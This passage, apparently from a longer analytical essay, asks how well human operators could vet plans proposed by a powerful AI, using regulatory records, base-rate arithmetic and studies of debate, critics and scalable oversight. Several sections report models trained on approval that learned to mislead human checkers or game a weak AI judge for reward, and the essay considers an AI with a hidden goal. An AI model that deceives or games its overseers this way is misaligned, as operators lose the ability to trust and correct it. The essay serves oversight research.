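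The first premise is true, but the word "some" makes it a weak claim, and the mercury at Southern Indian Lake is enough to establish it. In many of the worst cases in the records, someone also foresaw the harm. People warned about asbestos and MTBE, and those in charge did too little. Those cases carry over only if an AI's operators ignore warnings too.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if operators also have no better way to check a plan than dam boards and drug reviewers had. If operators can question the planner at length and have other AIs look for flaws in the plan, they might do better than those reviewers did, even on harder plans. The conclusion also gives no miss rate, since it would be true whether operators missed one dangerous plan in 1,000 or half of them.

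### Why the rates do not transfer

The share of approved plans that turn out to be harmful isn't enough to predict how well the same reviewers would do with an AI's plans, because it also depends on how many of the submitted plans were harmful. Suppose reviewers approved every sound plan, and 10% of the plans they approved did serious harm that they had missed. That is near the low end of the range for drugs that later get a new boxed warning or are withdrawn. If half of the submitted plans were harmful, the reviewers must have stopped 89% of the harmful ones. If only a tenth were harmful, they stopped none.

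Even if we knew how often reviewers miss harmful plans, we would also need to know how many submitted plans are harmful to work out what share of approved plans are. Suppose reviewers approve every sound plan and stop 80% of harmful ones. If 10 of 100 submitted plans are harmful, they approve 90 sound plans and 2 harmful ones, so 2.2% of approved plans are harmful. If 50 of the 100 are harmful, they approve 50 sound plans and 10 harmful ones, so 16.7% of approved plans are harmful. Nobody knows which case would be closer for a highly capable AI. It might submit very few harmful plans if it understood its operators well, or almost only harmful ones if it had a goal they didn't know about.

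The risk also grows with the number of plans approved. If a share *f* of approved plans is harmful and the plans are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 approved plans is harmful is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰. This chance is about 67% in the first case and nearly 100% in the second.

The 80% is invented and may be too high. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that assess teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in the assessments, experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of the largest. Misjudging a lesson is very different from proposing a dangerous plan, so the last two rows below show only how much the answer depends on the assumption.

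| Submitted plans that are harmful | Harmful plans stopped | Sound plans refused | Approved plans that are harmful | Chance of at least one in 50 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0% | 2.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% | 0% | 16.7% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 44% | 10% | 6.5% | 96% |
| 50% | 44% | 10% | 38.4% | over 99.9% |

Independence is a doubtful assumption when one AI writes all the plans and one person checks them. At the other extreme, the AI and the operator might share a blind spot that makes either all 50 approved plans harmful or none of them. If there is a 2.2% chance that all 50 are harmful, the chance of at least one harmful plan stays at 2.2%, and the expected number is about 1.1, the same as if the plans were independent. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in one partner's exercises, so they look more like clustered failures than independent ones.

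### Are an AI's plans harder to judge?

Research proposals provide the most direct evidence, because people have carried some of them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out an idea from either an AI or a human expert. Blind reviewers had scored the AI's ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. When the results were available, a second set of blind reviewers scored the AI's ideas 4.1 and the human ideas 4.8. On average, the forecasts were therefore about right for the human ideas but nearly two points too high for the AI's.

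That supports the premise that AI plans are at least as hard to judge, though the AI was a 2024 model and the ideas disappointed people without harming anyone. Scores before and after the work also correlated only weakly in most cases, so the reviewers weren't very good at predicting which ideas would do well.

Newer evidence points the other way. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 192 documents without being told which were AI proposals and which were recent human papers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored only 4 points lower for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success, so the reviewers apparently weren't fooled by good writing. But nobody carried out the AI proposals, so we don't know whether the reviewers were right. The human work used for comparison had also already made it into a paper. Reviewers identified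 the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, which may have affected their scores.

A second reason to expect trouble is that an AI can search through far more plans than a person can, and the plan that looks best is often one whose value somebody has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased. In its illustration (quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*), three options are each worth zero, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option that looks best appears to be worth 0.85. With 1,000 options, it would appear to be worth about 3.2.

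Searching can still find a better plan. If the options differ in real value by as much as the estimates err, the best-looking of three will appear 1.2 better than average and really be 0.6 better. A reviewer who knows this should mark down the estimate and may still approve the plan. A harm that nobody included in the estimate is more dangerous, because a wider search does nothing to avoid it and may find more plans that depend on it.

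Training can have the same effect as searching. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models that developers had trained to produce answers people rate highly, without intending to make them misleading. The training didn't make the models better at answering questions about long texts or at programming. But after the training, people who had 3 to 10 minutes to check an answer accepted wrong ones more often, by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

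Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw the same thing with a weaker AI as the judge. They rewarded a model for maths solutions that the judge accepted, and after a while the share of correct answers fell while the rewards kept rising. These experiments are good evidence for Yudkowsky's worry that an AI might find plans its operator approves by mistake, at least when developers train the AI on approval.

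Human planners also try to win approval. Flyvbjerg (2013) argues in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that promoters skew their figures to get it, so the projects that look best on paper tend to turn out worst. The railways he studied carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast, on average. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction came in 80% over budget. So the human records already include plans that people had made look better than they were. An AI would make the problem worse only if it was better at this than human promoters, or if reviewers had less to compare its plans with. They would have less at first. A reviewer can lower a railway's forecast by looking at how other railways turned out, but a new kind of AI has no such record.

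Plans that use unfamiliar methods are also harder to check. Yudkowsky compares the operators to medieval people looking at the design of an air conditioner. Some evidence suggests people can do better than that. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that had taught itself by playing and was far stronger than any human. Some of the ideas seemed to go beyond what people knew about chess. Four top grandmasters studied examples and got better at solving positions that depended on them. But these were some of the best players in the world, and a chess move has no effects outside the board. Reviewers of a real plan would also have to work out its other effects, which is harder than understanding why it works.

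The number of decisions is already a problem for reviewers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve every step of a task with hundreds of steps. People who had used Claude Code for 750 sessions let it run without approval in over 40% of sessions, about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted it in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't stopped watching. These figures date from the start of 2026 or earlier, and agents have since taken on much longer tasks.

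### Help that earlier reviewers did not have

Operators would have some advantages over the board at Southern Indian Lake. If the AI carries out only limited tasks, they should have less to check. The human records offer some support for this, since reviewers of weed-control insects did well partly because they had a narrow question to answer.

But a limited task can still lead to an extravagant plan. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gives the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom on a page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Mickey programs the broom to fill one cauldron with water and to make its expected score as high as possible. If the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, another bucket might raise that to 99.1%, so it keeps pouring. The example is hypothetical and applies to a particular kind of AI, and a designer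 could try to build one that stops when it is sure enough. Still, an operator can't rely on a small request to keep the plan modest.

An operator could also question the AI for as long as they liked, but experiments suggest that this is less useful than it sounds when the AI may be wrong or dishonest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with two advisers who argued for opposite answers. In the experiments with human advisers and judges, many mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser and became less accurate as a result.

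An honest AI wouldn't argue for an answer it believed to be false, so these experiments provide little evidence about questioning one. Even with an honest AI, the operator would have to think of the right questions, and the AI would have to choose how to present its answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can still steer the person who hears it.

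Adding a second AI to argue the other side looks more promising. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. After reading a debate between two AIs, people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy stayed at about 50%. The highest accuracy, 65%, came from groups that held a weighted vote after a debate. Guessing would score 50%, so debate helped people recover from wrong first impressions but didn't make them reliable. Participants were also shown the false statement, while someone checking an AI's plan may have to find a harm that nobody has mentioned.

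Kenton and colleagues found that a critic helped their weak judge too. When they trained the model to criticise solutions as well as write them, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same throughout training, and the model's own accuracy no longer collapsed. But they had to limit criticisms to 150 words, because otherwise the critic won nearly every time by writing very long ones. All of these experiments used maths problems with known answers.

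Using several critics helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer even more often, including models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

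In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models, and puts the usual figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters have errors of equal size with correlation *ρ*, their average is as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Ten models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6. Models with different instructions might list more varied harms than this suggests, since the formula covers only forecasts of the same quantity. But an operator shouldn't treat ten approvals from ten AIs as ten separate pieces of evidence.

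The critics may also be weaker than the planner. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play games in which one tries to supervise another, then calculated how well a chain of increasingly strong supervisors would do. They measured the models' general ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores. With a 400-point gap between the weakest supervisor and the model at the end of the chain, supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game but only 10% of the time in a game about hidden flaws in code. These are projections from artificial games, but in all of them success falls further as the gap grows, which is a bad sign for checking the plans of an AI much cleverer than its critics.

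Simulation could help with interactions between a plan's parts, which human assessors handle badly, because a program could work through far more combinations than any panel would. But a simulation contains only the processes built into it. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American weapons designers expected an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the designers knew the physics well, but their model left out the reaction of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Running the same model more times would not have corrected the error. Similarly, a simulation of Southern Indian Lake that left out bacteria in flooded soil would not have shown any mercury.

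### Three grounds for trusting a plan

Soares asks what could make someone at least 50% confident, before switching on a very powerful AI, that it would do what they hoped. He sorts the proposed answers into three groups. People might check the AI's output so thoroughly that its motives no longer matter. They might understand its thinking well enough to know that it never considered anything terrible. Or they might have used it on so many similar tasks that they could expect the next one to go well.

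Human review looks like the first of these, because reviewers read a plan and make a decision. But the records suggest that reading the plan accounts for a modest share of what reviewers catch. Drug reviewers also rely on trials of the drug itself and on experience with similar drugs. Testers of weed-control insects could look up what had happened after hundreds of earlier releases. When precedent was missing or misleading, as with reservoirs that had clay shores, reading the plan carefully didn't make up for it.

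Reviewers also rely on understanding the planner, usually without noticing. They know roughly what an engineer wants, what engineers learn at university and which corners a company might cut. This helps them decide where to be suspicious, though it isn't the detailed knowledge of a mind's workings that Soares has in mind. They would know much less about an AI, even with its plan in front of them.

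Soares thinks that checking an AI's output would fail for the most powerful plans, partly because a real plan branches depending on what happens. An AI might propose to build a laboratory, run experiments and decide what to do next based on the results. An operator who approves this is also approving decisions the AI hasn't made yet, and so is trusting its judgment. Human plans also leave decisions open, as Manitoba Hydro's licence did with some later decisions about water levels. But officials can watch a utility make those decisions over decades, and can order it to stop.

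He is also pessimistic about relying on precedent, because he can't think of an action powerful enough to end the danger from AI that people could practise safely first, and he expects a clever AI to notice when the practice is over. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in its 2026 incidents, when its pre-release tests hadn't led it to expect the models' behaviour. He considers understanding the AI's thinking the least hopeless of the three, but he doubts that current methods of building AI will allow it.

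These doubts depend on Soares's assumption that an early system could overpower the rest of the world. If AI improves more gradually, people would see many plans succeed or fail before they had to approve a decisive one, and precedent would be much more useful. Their position would be closer to a drug regulator's than he expects.

### When nobody can try the plan first

If an action can't be tried on a small scale or undone, direct precedent is gone and so is the chance to correct mistakes. The operator is left with an argument that the plan is safe, and whatever experience exists with its parts. Ord and colleagues explain how much confidence such an argument can justify. Let *X* be a catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

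P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if the report's reasoning is right. Suppose the reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

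Reviewers approved a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York on the basis of a flawed argument. Before it opened, physicists had calculated that the yearly risk of its destroying the Earth was below 1 in 500 million. Their reasoning took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Part of their evidence was that the Earth had survived natural collisions, but if it hadn't, nobody would have been around to observe that. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the error did no harm.

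Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, there is a one-in-a-million chance that both are wrong. The safety case for a later collider near Geneva followed this pattern. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once. They also argued that if such black holes didn't evaporate, those made by natural collisions would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues also suggest a "red" team whose job is to argue that the danger is real.

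An operator could ask for the same things, but independence would be hard to get if the AI that wrote the plan also wrote the safety case, or if the red team consisted of similar models. People could still test parts of the plan, and they could refuse to let the AI do anything irreversible unless the task required it. That would rule out few actions today. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions irreversible, although it used a Claude model to judge them, and the typical irreversible action was sending an email to a customer.

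How much risk to accept depends on what happens if the operator refuses. Critics of this kind of reasoning say it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. An irreversible plan from a powerful AI is different, because people can describe plausible ways for it to go badly wrong. But refusing may be dangerous too. Yudkowsky would accept odds that no drug regulator would, because he expects somebody to build a deadly AI soon if nobody prevents it. Someone who thinks the world can safely wait has good reason to refuse the same plan.
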